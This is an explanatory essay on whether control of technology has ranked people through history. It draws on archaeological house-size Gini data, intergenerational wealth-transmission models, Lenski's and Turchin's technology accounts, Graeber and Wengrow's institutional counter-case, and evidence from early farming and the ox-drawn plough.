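# Technology, power and inequality in history: whether control of technology has always ranked people, and whether new capabilities create or widen gaps

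## The two questions and how a gap is measured

Archaeologists, economic historians, sociologists and economists study who gained and who lost from technologies such as ploughs, weapons, factory machines, printed books, medicines and computers, and how long the difference lasted. Two questions recur in this research. The first is whether people who control important technologies have always ranked above those who do not, or outlived them. The second is whether a new human capability opens new gaps between people, widens old ones or closes them.

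These two questions can have different answers, so knowing who ended up on top is not enough to tell how a new capability changed the gaps between everyone else. Suppose a cheap medicine reaches every household in a country, and the poor gain most because they were the sickest. The gap in health narrows, but the owners of the patent may still grow far richer than anyone who takes the medicine. Or a new tool may divide a workforce into those who can use it and those who cannot, while the people at the top, whose wealth is in land, keep their position.

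### Control, ownership and access

Stratification is a lasting ranking of groups or households by wealth, power or status. A town is stratified if the same few families have owned its main street for a century, but one shopkeeper's good year is too brief to count. In *The economics of early inequality*, Dow and Reed (2023) describe ancient stratification, in which elites controlled access to land, inherited their privileges and often lived far better than commoners. A ranking can also last while the families in its upper ranks change. In *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, Bowles and Fochesato (2024) set out to explain why large differences in wealth persisted among households despite this movement.

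Control of a technology is the power to decide who uses it and who keeps what it yields. The proprietor of a launderette controls the machines because she sets the hours and prices and takes the money. Her customers only have access to them. Ownership is the legal form of control. The two usually go together, but if one man legally owns a van while his brother holds the keys and keeps the fares, the brother controls it.

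The Chumash, who lived by fishing, hunting and gathering on islands off southern California, show that owning the means of transport can raise people's rank even when the skill of making valuable goods is widespread. As Bowles and Fochesato recount, many island households made beads and exported them to the mainland in return for food and luxuries. Archaeologists have found no evidence that anyone forced them to. But the beads had to cross about forty kilometres of open sea in large plank canoes that ordinary households could not afford. In the century and a half after 1150 CE, the canoe owners became the core of a hereditary elite. One household, probably a canoe owner's, made fewer beads than its neighbours.

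Augmentation is anything that adds to what a person can do, such as reading glasses, writing or AI tools. Enhancement is augmentation that alters the body, brain or genes.

To say that control of technology has always ranked people is to say that it did so in every period, on every continent and for every important technology. The claim would be false if a group firmly controlled an important technology and still ended up below people who lacked it, or died out before them. A group's fall from the top is not enough to refute it. At Ban Non Wat, a village in what is now Thailand, some households grew rich in the Bronze Age by controlling the trade in copper, marble and sea shells. Their wealth lasted about eight generations and then collapsed, probably because bronze had become easier to get. They lost their rank when they lost their hold on the supply, which is consistent with the claim.

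Definitions can also make the claim impossible to refute. If a historian counts a technology as important only when the people who controlled it rose to the top, there can be no counterexamples. And since control includes keeping the proceeds, whoever controls a lucrative technology gains something from it by definition. To test the claim fairly, a historian has to decide beforehand which technologies mattered, for example by how much food, force or output they added, and then find out what happened to the people who controlled them. The weaker claim that control usually helps is harder to refute, and testing it requires counting cases.

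### Widened gaps and new gaps

A gap widens when the same people stay ahead and the distance grows. A capability creates a new gap when the people who have it move ahead of others who were previously level with them or ahead of them.

At Ban Non Wat, trade seems to have widened an existing gap. Long-distance trade needed capital, so the better-off households probably entered it first and put the profits into further trade. The Chumash case is closer to a new gap, since archaeologists have found no reliable sign of inherited wealth or leadership on the islands before 1150. But someone had to pay for the first canoes, which suggests that some difference in means already existed. Pure cases of either kind are probably rare. The important question is how much of the later ranking a person could have predicted from the earlier one.

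### The Gini coefficient and the size of houses

The usual measure of a gap across a whole population is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. It is the average absolute difference between each household and every household, including itself, divided by twice the mean. Four houses of 20, 40, 60 and 80 square metres have a Gini of 0.25. Doubling the size of every house leaves the figure unchanged, because only relative size counts.

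The Gini coefficient does not track which households are rich and which are poor. If the richest and poorest households swapped places overnight, it would stay the same. A rise in the Gini therefore shows that inequality has grown, but not whether an existing gap has widened or a new one has opened.

Most of the human past left no tax rolls or wills from which to compute a Gini coefficient, so archaeologists use floor plans. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025), in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*, explain that houses survive well and belong to households, that excavators have always recorded their dimensions, and that people tend to build larger ones when they can afford to. Comparing houses of one period in one settlement or region also holds climate, materials and custom roughly constant. Their project assembled about 53,000 residential buildings from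 some four thousand settlements. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical Gini of about 0.25 for the smallest independent settlements, with or without farming.

In a few places, written records allow a check on Gini estimates based on houses. On the Greek island of Delos, inscriptions give a wealth Gini of 0.51 and houses give 0.54. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, Spanish colonial documents give an income Gini of 0.8 and houses give 0.75. The estimates agree closely, but they come from only two places, and the written records measure wealth on Delos and income in Tenochtitlan.

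Wealth (what people own) is normally more unequal than income (what they receive over a period). Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, argue that house size followed income before industrialization. Total floor area grew with settlement size at almost exactly the rate that models of cities predict for incomes (an exponent of 1.156 against a predicted 1.167). They conclude that houses provide only a minimum estimate of wealth inequality. In the Delos figures, houses are slightly more unequal than recorded wealth, which does not quite fit this conclusion, but the difference is small.

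Several kinds of people drop out of sight in a floor plan:

- Landlords. Archaeologists can seldom tell an owner from a tenant, so a man with forty tenements appears only as the occupant of his own house. In Edinburgh in 1860, tenants rented 87% of private housing.
- Servants and workers who lived in grand houses, and whose poverty vanishes into the floor area of their employers.
- The landless and the enslaved, who are often missing from wealth data altogether. Bowles and Fochesato adjust their estimates for this.

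All three omissions tend to make past societies look more equal than they were. Errors of preservation can make them look either more or less equal. Large buildings survive better and attract more excavation, but excavators may fail to recognise a palace as somebody's home. Munson, Scholnick and colleagues (2023) add in *Beyond house size* that a Maya house changes size and shape as it turns into a mound.

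A deeper objection is that a household may be poor in one kind of wealth and rich in another. Hutson's *Uncorrelated Inequalities* compares two large Maya cities. At Tikal, households with more obsidian also tended to have more sea shell and a wider range of goods. At Chunchucmil, floor area was not associated with obsidian, fine pottery or other resources. Hutson scored 113 Chunchucmil compounds on six measures. The Ginis for the individual measures ranged from 0.465 to 0.725, with a mean of 0.556. When he added up each compound's scores and computed a single Gini from the totals, it fell to 0.357, because strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another. The result depends on giving all six measures equal weight, and it is not obvious that grinding stones should count as much as buildings. Still, the objection matters for stratification, because households are ranked only if the same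 ones come out ahead on most of the things that matter, and house size alone cannot establish that.

### How inequality passes from parents to children

A Gini is a snapshot. To explain why some gaps fade and others last, Bowles and Fochesato use a short model of how wealth moves between generations. A child's eventual wealth is

w = βw′ + (1 − β)w̄ + λ

where w′ is the parents' wealth, w̄ is the average and λ is a shock, meaning a piece of good or bad luck unrelated to the parents' wealth, such as an illness, a theft or a bumper harvest. All wealth is in logarithms, so equal steps stand for equal proportions. The number β is transmission: how much of parents' advantage reaches their children. At β = 0 every generation starts afresh. At β = 1 the whole advantage passes on.

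The model yields a formula for lasting inequality in three steps, which Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, set out. Take the variance of log wealth, V, as the measure of inequality. Passing wealth on shrinks every family's distance from the average by the factor β, which shrinks the variance by β². Fresh luck then adds its own variance, σ². So the next generation's inequality is β²V + σ². Inequality settles when what regression towards the average removes equals what luck puts in, that is, when V = β²V + σ². Solving for V gives

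V = σ² / (1 − β²)

Lasting inequality therefore equals the variance of one generation's luck multiplied by 1/(1 − β²). As β rises from 0 towards 1, this multiplier grows slowly at first and then very steeply. The last column of the table is for a family that starts twice as rich as average.

| Transmission (β) | Multiplier | Expected lead of the great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 0.476 | 1.29 | 8% above average |
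| 0.8 | 2.78 | 43% above average |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 66% above average |
| 1 | no limit | still twice the average |

At β = 1, old differences don't shrink, and each generation's luck adds to inequality. If that luck has a variance of 1, inequality goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit. When β is above 1, inequality grows faster still, because the rich pull away from the average even without luck. Bowles and Fochesato connect a β above 1 with poverty traps, and suggest that it can arise where large fortunes earn better returns than small ones, or where the wealthy can buy political power and use it to get wealthier.

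These multipliers apply to the variance of log wealth, which makes the differences look larger than they are. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, roughly tracks the Gini. Raising β from 0.476 to 0.9 multiplies the variance by about four but the standard deviation by only about two.

The figure of 0.476 is the average for material wealth (land, livestock, household goods) in the small-scale societies that Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues studied. They matched parents with grown children in 21 populations of foragers, herders and farmers. The lowest individual result was 0.02, for household utensils among the Tsimane of Bolivia. The result for estates in East Anglia between 1540 and 1845 was 0.64, and one group of herders had an even higher result, but with a very wide margin of error.

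The average is probably too low. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues estimate that correcting for errors in measuring material wealth might raise its β by about 20 to 40%, which would put the average between 0.57 and 0.67 and the multiplier between about 1.5 and 1.8. They also stress that β describes a resemblance between parents and children and does not identify its cause. Inheritance, training, useful contacts and marriage among the rich all contribute to the resemblance.

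The model may also be too simple because it links each generation's wealth only to that of the generation before. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* cites work on modern societies in which grandparents' wealth predicts a person's wealth even after accounting for the parents' wealth. Some estimates of the correlation over five generations in these societies reach 0.70 to 0.75. Where these findings hold, old advantages fade more slowly than the table suggests.

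### Luck and inheritance

The formula separates two effects a new technology can have. If it falls to people at random, as when ore turns up under some fields and not others, it raises the shocks, σ². If it goes mainly to the children of the rich, because only they can pay for it, it raises β. This reading extends the model, which Bowles and Fochesato built to explain ancient wealth and do not propose as a general rule about technologies.

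A numerical example shows why it is useful to separate luck from inheritance. If shocks have a variance of 1 and β is 0.476, lasting inequality is 1.29. A technology that arrives by luck and doubles the variance of the shocks raises inequality to 2.59, while one that leaves the shocks alone but raises β to 0.8 brings it to 2.78. An archaeologist measuring houses could hardly tell the two resulting societies apart. But after three generations, most of a family's lead has still disappeared in the first society, while about half of it remains in the second.

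Luck is therefore the natural source of new gaps, while a high β preserves and widens existing ones. A single technology can create a gap and then preserve or widen it, if the first people to get it are merely lucky and their children inherit it. Custom can counteract either effect. In five hoe-farming populations for which Bowles and Fochesato cite data, people outside the immediate family ate more than a third of the food a household produced. Sharing on that scale reduces the effect of shocks before they become differences in wealth.

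The model covers households within one population. It does not include one people conquering another, so judging whether control of a technology decides who survives requires other evidence.

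## Two accounts of why technology and rank go together

Societies with more powerful technology have generally been larger and, before industrialization, usually more unequal. Scholars mostly accept this pattern but disagree about its cause. Some think technology itself produces rank, because it creates wealth and force that a few people can keep for themselves. Others think rank comes from laws, offices, customs and political choices, and that technology only makes certain rankings possible.

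### The case that technology ranks people

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An important technology yields a surplus (goods beyond what people need to stay alive and keep working), or force, or both.
2. Some people control the technology and others do not.
3. The people who control it win out over the rest, by taking the surplus or by conquering or outliving them.
4. Therefore technology has always stratified people.

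The American sociologist Gerhard Lenski gave the classic version in *Power and Privilege* (1966). In the passages collected as *Gerhard Lenski in his own Words*, he assumes that people by nature depend on one another, favour themselves or their own group when the stakes are high, and want more than there is to go round. From these assumptions he derives two laws of distribution. The first is that people share what they produce only as far as they must to keep those who are useful to them alive and working. The second is that the distribution of nearly all of the surplus depends on power, which he defines as the ability to get one's way against opposition.

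Suppose a village needs 100 cartloads of grain a year and harvests exactly that. It cannot support a lord. If better ploughs raise the harvest to 150 cartloads, a lord can take 50 and leave the families no hungrier than before. Lenski therefore predicted that inequality would rise with the size of the surplus. He called technology the most important single cause of differences in distribution, but he also named the natural environment, the share of men who fight, and the strength of constitutional government.

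He also complicated the first premise by arguing that, before modern birth control, a society without an elite would have had no surplus, because population would have grown as fast as production. In the village above, the extra grain would have kept more children alive until there were 150 families and nothing to spare. If he was right, ploughs alone do not produce a lasting surplus, and rank partly causes the surplus that is supposed to explain it.

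Lenski wrote in the 1991 edition of his textbook *Human Societies* that most societies in history changed very little, and that almost none of those lasted into the twentieth century. When societies fought over land and other resources, he argued, the more technologically advanced ones usually won, a view that Jared Diamond later made famous. "Usually" is weaker than the "always" in the conclusion above. A society can also disappear while most of its people live on under new rulers.

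Lenski's prediction failed for industrial societies, as he acknowledged. Factories yield a far larger surplus than ploughs, so his theory implied that industrial societies would be the most unequal. He found instead that inequality rose from foragers through simple gardeners to a peak in agrarian states, then fell in industrial societies. His theory had left some room for this, because he had allowed that individually weak people can combine against the powerful, especially in democracies with egalitarian beliefs. He also suggested that elites came to depend on common people after the French Revolution introduced mass conscription, and that this may have helped those people win the vote and trade unions. George Orwell made a related argument about cheap and costly weapons.

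The turn does not appear in every kind of inequality. Nielsen, in *The Ecological-Evolutionary Typology of Human Societies and the Evolution of Social Inequality*, checked Lenski's types against comparative data. Measures of social complexity rose steadily from foraging to agrarian societies, but measures of freedom and of sexual inequality among men changed direction at the agrarian stage. So whether a bigger surplus means more inequality depends partly on what the researcher measures.

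### A statistical test over ten thousand years

The strongest statistical support for the technology account comes from *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), which used Seshat, a databank of standardized facts about past societies. The databank covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE.

The team asked which of 17 possible causes best predicted how complex a society would be a century later, given how complex it already was. The candidates included farming, war, irrigation, markets, money, class division, moralizing religion and human sacrifice. They tried every combination, more than 100,000 in all, and preferred those that fitted the data well with few terms.

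The models that fit best combined farming with war. Complexity grew with the productivity of farming, how long people had farmed and the range of military technology in use. The strongest predictor was the joint spread of iron weapons and cavalry. Models that combined farming with public works, trade or record-keeping fit much worse.

For the size of societies, Turchin and colleagues arrived at this equation, to which they add a random error:

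S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16M

S is the scale of a society now and S′ is its scale a century later. Scale is a logarithmic measure that combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement. A score of 3 corresponds to about a thousand people and 6 to about a million. A is the farming yield in tonnes per hectare, and L is the number of years since farming began. M is 0 if a society has neither iron weapons nor cavalry, 1 if it has one of them and 2 if it has both.

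For a region that has farmed for three thousand years and harvests one tonne per hectare, the equation settles at a scale of about 4.6, or some 36,000 people, without iron or cavalry. With both, it settles at about 6, or a million people, with roughly two-thirds of that rise occurring in four centuries. These figures are only approximate because the published coefficients are rounded, but the pace fits the historical record, in which very large empires arose three or four centuries after cavalry reached each major region of Eurasia.

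None of the study's three outcomes measures inequality between households. Besides scale, they are the average number of levels in a society's administrative, military and settlement hierarchies, and a score for specialized government, which counts such things as professional soldiers, full-time officials, judges and courts. The number of levels doesn't show how much better people at the top live than those at the bottom. Two kingdoms with the same population, army and courts would get the same scores even if landlords took half the harvest in one and farmers owned their fields in the other.

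The team tested class division only as a possible cause, to see whether it helps to build states. It entered just one of the three best models, and its effect there was not statistically significant. The team did not test whether ploughs or weapons divide people into classes.

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that large groups, political hierarchy and high wealth inequality often coincide, but not always. Turchin's wider theory also links size and inequality. According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, his 2025 book *The Great Holocene Transformation* argues that competition between societies led to oppression and inequality within them, but also to institutions that promote cooperation and welfare. If both happened, a state's size is a poor guide to how unequally its people lived.

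### How reliable are the data?

Turchin told the magazine *Science*, in a remark that Big Think reprinted, that most archaeologists oppose the theory that war built large societies. He attributed their opposition to a dislike of the idea that war could have good effects, but the published criticisms are more substantial.

The most serious problem concerns missing data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes a 2019 study in *Nature* in which several of Seshat's architects reported that complex societies came before moralizing gods. Critics showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the team had recorded them as evidence that moralizing gods were absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the paper was retracted in 2021.

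In the 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues handled gaps by multiple imputation, which means estimating each missing value many times from the known ones and including the uncertainty in the results. But for the general range of military technology, they kept a rule that resembles the old one. A society scores 1 for a weapon if there is evidence that people used it, and 0 otherwise. They do this to measure the weapons people used, rather than those they only knew about. But large, literate states leave more evidence of everything, so the rule could exaggerate the link between arms and complexity. The result for iron and cavalry is probably safer, because it rests on separate data about the spread of each.

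*Coding culture* warns that research assistants who code data without expert knowledge often cannot tell when they know too little to decide, and it recommends bringing in experts for questions of interpretation. Assistants do better with plain facts, such as whether graves contain goods. By that standard, the presence of horses or iron is easier to code than whether an ancient official counts as a full-time bureaucrat.

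Seshat's measure of complexity has some independent support. *The two types of society* applied a different method to 51 Seshat variables and largely reproduced the earlier findings. This does not establish what caused the complexity, and Turchin and colleagues call their causal conclusions provisional. They could not separate the effect of iron from that of cavalry because the two spread so closely together, and they accept that an unmeasured factor may have caused both war and growth.

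In 2026 the archaeologist Gary Feinman, the economist Oded Galor and the anthropologist Nikolay Kradin disputed conclusions that Turchin's group draws from the data. Feinman and Kradin had co-authored the 2022 study. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos report that Turchin defends his method in general by arguing that unpredictable individuals can still form predictable populations, just as the random motion of molecules produces the laws of thermodynamics. This is a fair reply to historians who think the past is too varied for equations, but it doesn't address gaps in the evidence.

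The Incas pose a different difficulty. They had neither iron weapons nor cavalry, yet they built the only empire in the Americas before 1500 on the scale of the great Eurasian ones. Turchin and colleagues suggest that llamas helped by carrying supplies. Walter Scheidel, a historian sympathetic to this kind of research, replies in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) that llamas do little to explain such a large and diverse empire.

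### The case that institutions rank people

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made the best-known recent case for the other account in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argue that for most of the human past, people experimented with many ways of living together, including ways to avoid or undo hierarchy, and that we need to explain how people "got stuck" in lasting submission to authority. A sympathetic essay in the Chicago Review describes the book's answer to that question as its core. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a related case about industrial machines.

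Much of the evidence comes from societies whose rank does not match their tools. Scheidel (2022) describes this evidence at length in *Resetting History's Dial?* before criticising it. At Göbekli Tepe, near the border between Turkey and Syria, foragers raised impressive stone pillars from about 9000 BCE, apparently without chiefs, a state or farms. Graeber and Wengrow also point to foragers who gathered in large groups for part of the year, some with state-like features, and scattered into small bands for the rest, presumably with much the same tools in both seasons. Some early cities lasted for centuries without any sign of palaces or temples.

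If farming led to ranking, it did so slowly. Graeber and Wengrow write that in most places marked inequality of wealth appeared only millennia after farming began. They estimate that the transition to farming itself took about 3,000 years in northern China and 5,000 in Mexico, with many communities moving in and out of cultivation.

Both accounts depend on the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one without which something cannot happen, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Horses are necessary for a horse race but not sufficient, since plenty of towns have horses and no races.

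Turchin and colleagues conclude that farming is necessary but not sufficient for large states. In 23% of the 88 regions they studied where farming was common by 500 BCE, no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres appeared before 1500. Graeber and Wengrow agree that bureaucratic empires were possible only with cereal farming and storage, but they think this is too broad to explain much.

Lasting rank among households does not require farming, as the Chumash canoe owners of California show. The 2022 study could not take full account of such cases because, according to the paper, Seshat still lacked the hierarchical fishing societies of the Pacific coast of North America, Peru and Korea. The researchers would like to add them.

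Scheidel accepts that farming came slowly, but denies that this changes the long-run picture. If the shift to full farming took several thousand years, he sees no reason to expect inequality to have arrived faster. He uses the book's own map to argue that the earliest large-scale societies all arose in regions where people had domesticated crops early. The early farming regions that produced no such societies had crops that stored badly, were hard to seize or yielded little. He thinks the seasonal gatherings also count against the book's argument, since people who already accept authority for part of the year may find it easier to accept it all year.

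The point about crops has less statistical support than the rest of his case. Turchin and colleagues included a variable for whether a society lived mainly on grain, which is easy to store and tax, or on root crops. The variable appeared in only one of their three best models, where its effect was negative and not significant. But they were testing the growth of states, and grain might still affect inequality between households.

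Scheidel also offers an explanation of how people got stuck. As farming populations grew, fewer farmers could have gone back to living off wild food. They also had houses, heavy equipment and stores of grain that they couldn't carry away or easily defend. This left them less free to reject a ruler than foragers, who could leave. This seems to be the best objection to Graeber and Wengrow, because it explains how a technology could limit people's political choices without determining them.

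Other specialists attacked the book's evidence. The archaeologist Michael E. Smith called its treatment of early cities "Shoddy Scholarship in Support of Pedestrian Conclusions" in the subtitle of his review, *Early Cities in The Dawn of Everything* (2022). Graeber and Wengrow concede that evidence for the first phases of cities is generally poor, partly because the lowest layers of sites on river plains are hard to excavate. Some early cities that seem to have had no palace may therefore have had one that archaeologists haven't found.

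### Where the two accounts part

One disagreement is about timing. If technology causes ranking, new rankings should follow a new tool after a lag that scholars can state in advance. In the data of Turchin and colleagues, the most common gap between farming and the first large state was about two thousand years, and in some regions it was far longer. The gap between cavalry and very large empires was shorter and more regular. As Scheidel says, a long lag does not refute the technology account. But if the account allows a lag of any length, a farming society that remains equal can always be described as still changing, and no evidence could count against the account. The military evidence is more persuasive because its lag is shorter and more regular, although it concerns the size of states rather than rank within them.

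The accounts also differ on who benefits. Lenski argues that the surplus goes to the powerful, which leaves open how they became powerful. If owning the new tool raised them above their neighbours, technology explains the ranking. If they already ranked higher and used their position to get the tool, older institutions explain who came out ahead, and technology explains only how much there was to take. Kamehameha I, for example, already ruled one of several Hawaiian chiefdoms when Western weapons became available. The weapons made his kingdom much larger, and he soon united the islands.

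The most direct test is to compare societies with the same tools. If technology settles rank, they should be about equally unequal. Lenski expected some variation among societies of the same technological type, but larger differences between types. Mounted warfare is hard to reconcile with a strict version of his view, because stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented it and empires later adopted it. Testing his view statistically means measuring how much of the variation in inequality is between societies at different levels of technology and how much is among those at the same level. This cannot be calculated from Seshat's complexity scores, but the measurements of house sizes allow a first estimate.

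## Farming: did new tools make people unequal?

Farming is the oldest large test of the claim that technology makes people unequal. It changed how most people worked, and houses from before and after its adoption survive in many parts of the world. If important tools create inequality by themselves, villages should have become more unequal soon after their inhabitants took up crops, herds or ploughs.

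### A lag of more than a thousand years

Kohler and colleagues dated each settlement by how long cultivation had been common in its region. Farming began thousands of years earlier in some regions than in others, so comparing settlements by calendar date would mix old farming societies with new ones. Their sample has 47,019 dwellings at 1,173 sites, each with at least five dwellings of about the same date. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each site from the floor areas of its dwellings.

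| Years since cultivation became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

For about fifteen centuries after farming began, farmers' houses were hardly more unequal than foragers' houses. This period was somewhat shorter in Asia and longer in Europe, where farmers spreading west and north founded new villages instead of crowding into old ones.

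Nearly all the later increase came in places that belonged to a wider hierarchy of villages and towns, especially those near the top, while the smallest independent settlements stayed near 0.25. Kohler and colleagues think farming increased inequality indirectly, by letting populations grow until good land ran short and large towns formed. In their account, poor families then had fewer places to go, and moving to a town broke the face-to-face ties through which villagers had made one another share.

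In the house record, economic elites appear long after both settled life and farming. This timing also counts against the suggestion by Acemoglu and his fellow economist James Robinson that a political elite probably had to force foragers to settle down.

The time since farming began is a rough measure of a society's level of technology, and it predicts inequality poorly. The published averages and spreads imply that it accounts for about a tenth of the variation between sites. A fuller model that also includes a settlement's rank, land use, metals, animals, government and region accounts for about a third. Most of the variation is therefore among societies with broadly similar tools, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Lenski's view.

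The mix of places changes from row to row in the table because the team used whatever data its regional specialists could obtain. East Asia and the south-eastern United States supply much of the second row, central Mexico a third of the next, and Britain nearly two-thirds of the one after that. This changing mix may explain some of the jump after 1,500 years, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because inequality in the leading settlements also rose within Asia and within the Americas.

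The link between tools and inequality varied by tool and over time. Across the whole sample, horse riding was associated with more unequal houses and iron smelting with more equal ones, other things being equal. But in the first 1,500 years after farming began, iron was associated with more inequality. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the link reversed as iron spread, because iron did little for ordinary production when it was rare but helped poorer people produce more once it became common.

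### Crops, herds and ploughs, before and after

Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) used the same database for a closer test in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*. They examined three changes that should each have raised output: growing crops, keeping herds, and using animals to pull ploughs and loads. In nine regions, they compared house inequality in the 2,000 years before each change became common with the 2,000 years after. They found no robust change in inequality after any of the three.

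All of their 90% credible intervals included zero, so the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in inequality. A 90% credible interval is a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions.

A range that includes zero can mean that the effect was small or that the data are too imprecise to show its size. The estimates for Western Asia and Cyprus have narrow ranges close to zero, so any effect there was probably very small. The ranges for the Andes are wide because few sites were available, so we can learn almost nothing from them.

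Kerig and colleagues also report 50% intervals, which have only an even chance of containing the true value. By that weak standard, inequality rose slightly after people adopted crops and tended to fall after they adopted herds and ploughs. They suggest it may have fallen because, where land is plentiful, a farm is as large as one team of oxen can work, so farms end up similar in size. They rightly treat this explanation as tentative, since the evidence for the fall is weak.

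They conclude that higher productivity is necessary for great inequality but not sufficient. The technology account holds only if a new tool yields a surplus and somebody controls the tool. Early farming may have met neither condition. According to Bowles and Fochesato, it probably produced no more food per hour of work than foraging, and the first farmers tended to be shorter and less healthy than the foragers they replaced. And while land was abundant, nobody could easily stop a neighbour from planting seeds. Farming was an important technology that spread without anyone controlling it. Its early history therefore refutes the claim that important technologies always rank people, but not the claim that *control* of technology does.

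### How early farmers kept inequality down

Lack of opportunity may be only part of the explanation. Bowles and Fochesato think many early farmers also actively resisted anyone who tried to get ahead, and they borrow the phrase "aggressively egalitarian" from the archaeologist Ian Hodder. Hodder's main evidence is Çatalhöyük, a large village that farmers founded in what is now Turkey a little before 7000 BCE.

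Households there kept their grain in bins deep inside the house, but they seem to have shared the meat of large animals at feasts. The people buried under a house were mostly not close biological relatives. Large millstones took a lot of work to make and could have lasted a century, and only about 30% of households had one. When people abandoned a house, they smashed its millstones long before the stones had worn out, so no child could inherit them. One elaborate house that held two-thirds of the known millstones burned down with its tools and stores still inside. Archaeologists cannot tell whether the fire was arson or an accident, and breaking a millstone may have had a ritual meaning unconnected with equality.

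The levelling was incomplete, whatever its motive. *But some were more equal than others* compares neighbouring, contemporary houses at Çatalhöyük. They differed greatly in grinding capacity, and also in paintings, imported goods and number of burials, but less in storage space. Inequality in house size also rose. Bowles and Fochesato put the Gini at 0.206 in 6650 BCE and at an average of about 0.5 over the three centuries after 6475 BCE. The inhabitants eventually left the site, and they had plenty of empty land around it to move to.

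Bowles and Fochesato use a computer simulation to show how long periods of equality could alternate with short bursts of inequality. Its agents meet in pairs and divide up food. *Sharers* split it and give way to anyone who demands everything. *Grabbers* demand everything. *Civics* share with those who share, but join forces against grabbers. When civics are common, grabbers lose and disappear. Once they are gone, civics and sharers behave identically, so the number of civics can fall by chance until the group can no longer defend itself and grabbers return. In one simulated group, the Gini coefficient passed 0.5 three times in 9,000 years and soon fell back each time. The simulation shows only that such a history is possible.

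Archaeologists who look only at house sizes can miss differences in power. Among recent farmers in New Guinea, as Kerig and colleagues describe, a "big-man" gained prestige and power by gathering pigs and shell valuables and then giving them away. He kept little of this wealth, so his house was not much larger than other people's. The six New Guinea communities they examined had an average Gini of 0.25, so the floor plans alone would suggest near-equality.

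### The plough and the price of land

Bowles and Fochesato agree that farming by itself did little to increase inequality. In their data for western Eurasia (Europe, the Mediterranean lands and Mesopotamia), four groups of foragers average a Gini of 0.307, and 90 groups of early farmers average 0.355. To check whether this difference could be chance, they shuffled the labels "forager" and "farmer" among the sites 10,000 times. About a quarter of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so chance could explain the difference.

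They hold that the important change came thousands of years later, with the ox-drawn plough. Early farmers worked small plots intensively with hoes. Their economies were *labour-limited*: land was easy to get, and a household's harvest depended on how much work it could put in. In a *land-limited* economy, land or some other form of material wealth limits production, so an extra field is worth more relative to an extra worker.

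The move from one to the other could have begun without coercion. A household with oxen and a plough could prepare two to fifteen times as much land as one with hoes. But a team took a lot of work to train and a lot of feed to keep, and was probably not worth having on less than about five hectares. Only households that were already fairly well off could start, so on this account the plough widened an existing gap. Land was now worth more to these households than to their neighbours, so they could get the use of their neighbours' land through a deal that suited both sides. As others copied them, the fields within walking distance of the village filled up. Families without oxen became tenants, or worked for the plough owners at harvest, when even a rich household needed more hands than it had.

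A simple model gives the logic. Let T be the land a household farms, m the manure it spreads (counted as the extra land it is equivalent to), L the household's labour and x the work of its oxen (counted as the labour it replaces). Output is

Q = B(T + m)^φ × (L + x)^(1 − φ)

where B is the general productivity of the method and φ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of land. An extra unit of land adds φQ/(T + m) to output, and an extra unit of labour adds (1 − φ)Q/(L + x). Dividing the one by the other gives the value of land in terms of labour:

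[φ/(1 − φ)] × (L + x)/(T + m)

If φ = 0.5, the first term is 1. Suppose a hoe-farming household has two workers, two hectares, and manure worth another two hectares. An extra hectare is then worth 2/4, or half a worker. If the household gets oxen that do the work of ten people, it has the labour of twelve. If it also farms twelve hectares without manure, an extra hectare is worth 12/12, or one worker. The household has six times as much land as before, yet an extra hectare is worth twice as much to it, because the oxen have made labour much less scarce.

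This outcome is not guaranteed. If the oxen replaced only four workers on the same twelve hectares, an extra hectare would be worth 6/12, the same as before. Bowles and Fochesato think land also mattered more in plough farming (a higher φ), which would strengthen the effect. But in the model, ploughs make land scarce only if they save labour faster than farmers bring new land into use, or if φ rises enough to make up the difference. A region with plenty of empty land might therefore adopt ploughs and stay fairly equal.

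Their evidence is a comparison of averages:

| Economy and government | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-limited, no state | 90 | 0.355 |
| Land-limited, no state | 16 | 0.577 |
| Land-limited, early "proto-state" | 45 | 0.706 |

Shuffling the labels of the first two groups produced a gap as large as the real one only about once in 10,000 tries. Date alone doesn't explain the gap either. Between 5100 and 3900 BCE, when both kinds of economy existed, eight land-limited sites averaged 0.473 and 64 labour-limited sites averaged 0.341.

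Sixteen sites is still a small number, and not all of them owed their inequality to ploughs. The earliest, in what is now Bulgaria, depended on copper or salt. At Provadia, near the Black Sea, villagers boiled brine from natural springs into blocks of salt that people across the Balkans used as currency. One excavated oven could make about ten tonnes a year, and the villagers built a wall three metres high to protect their wealth. They left when the springs dried up. Provadia supports the general idea that a scarce and valuable asset leads to inequality, but it isn't evidence about ploughs.

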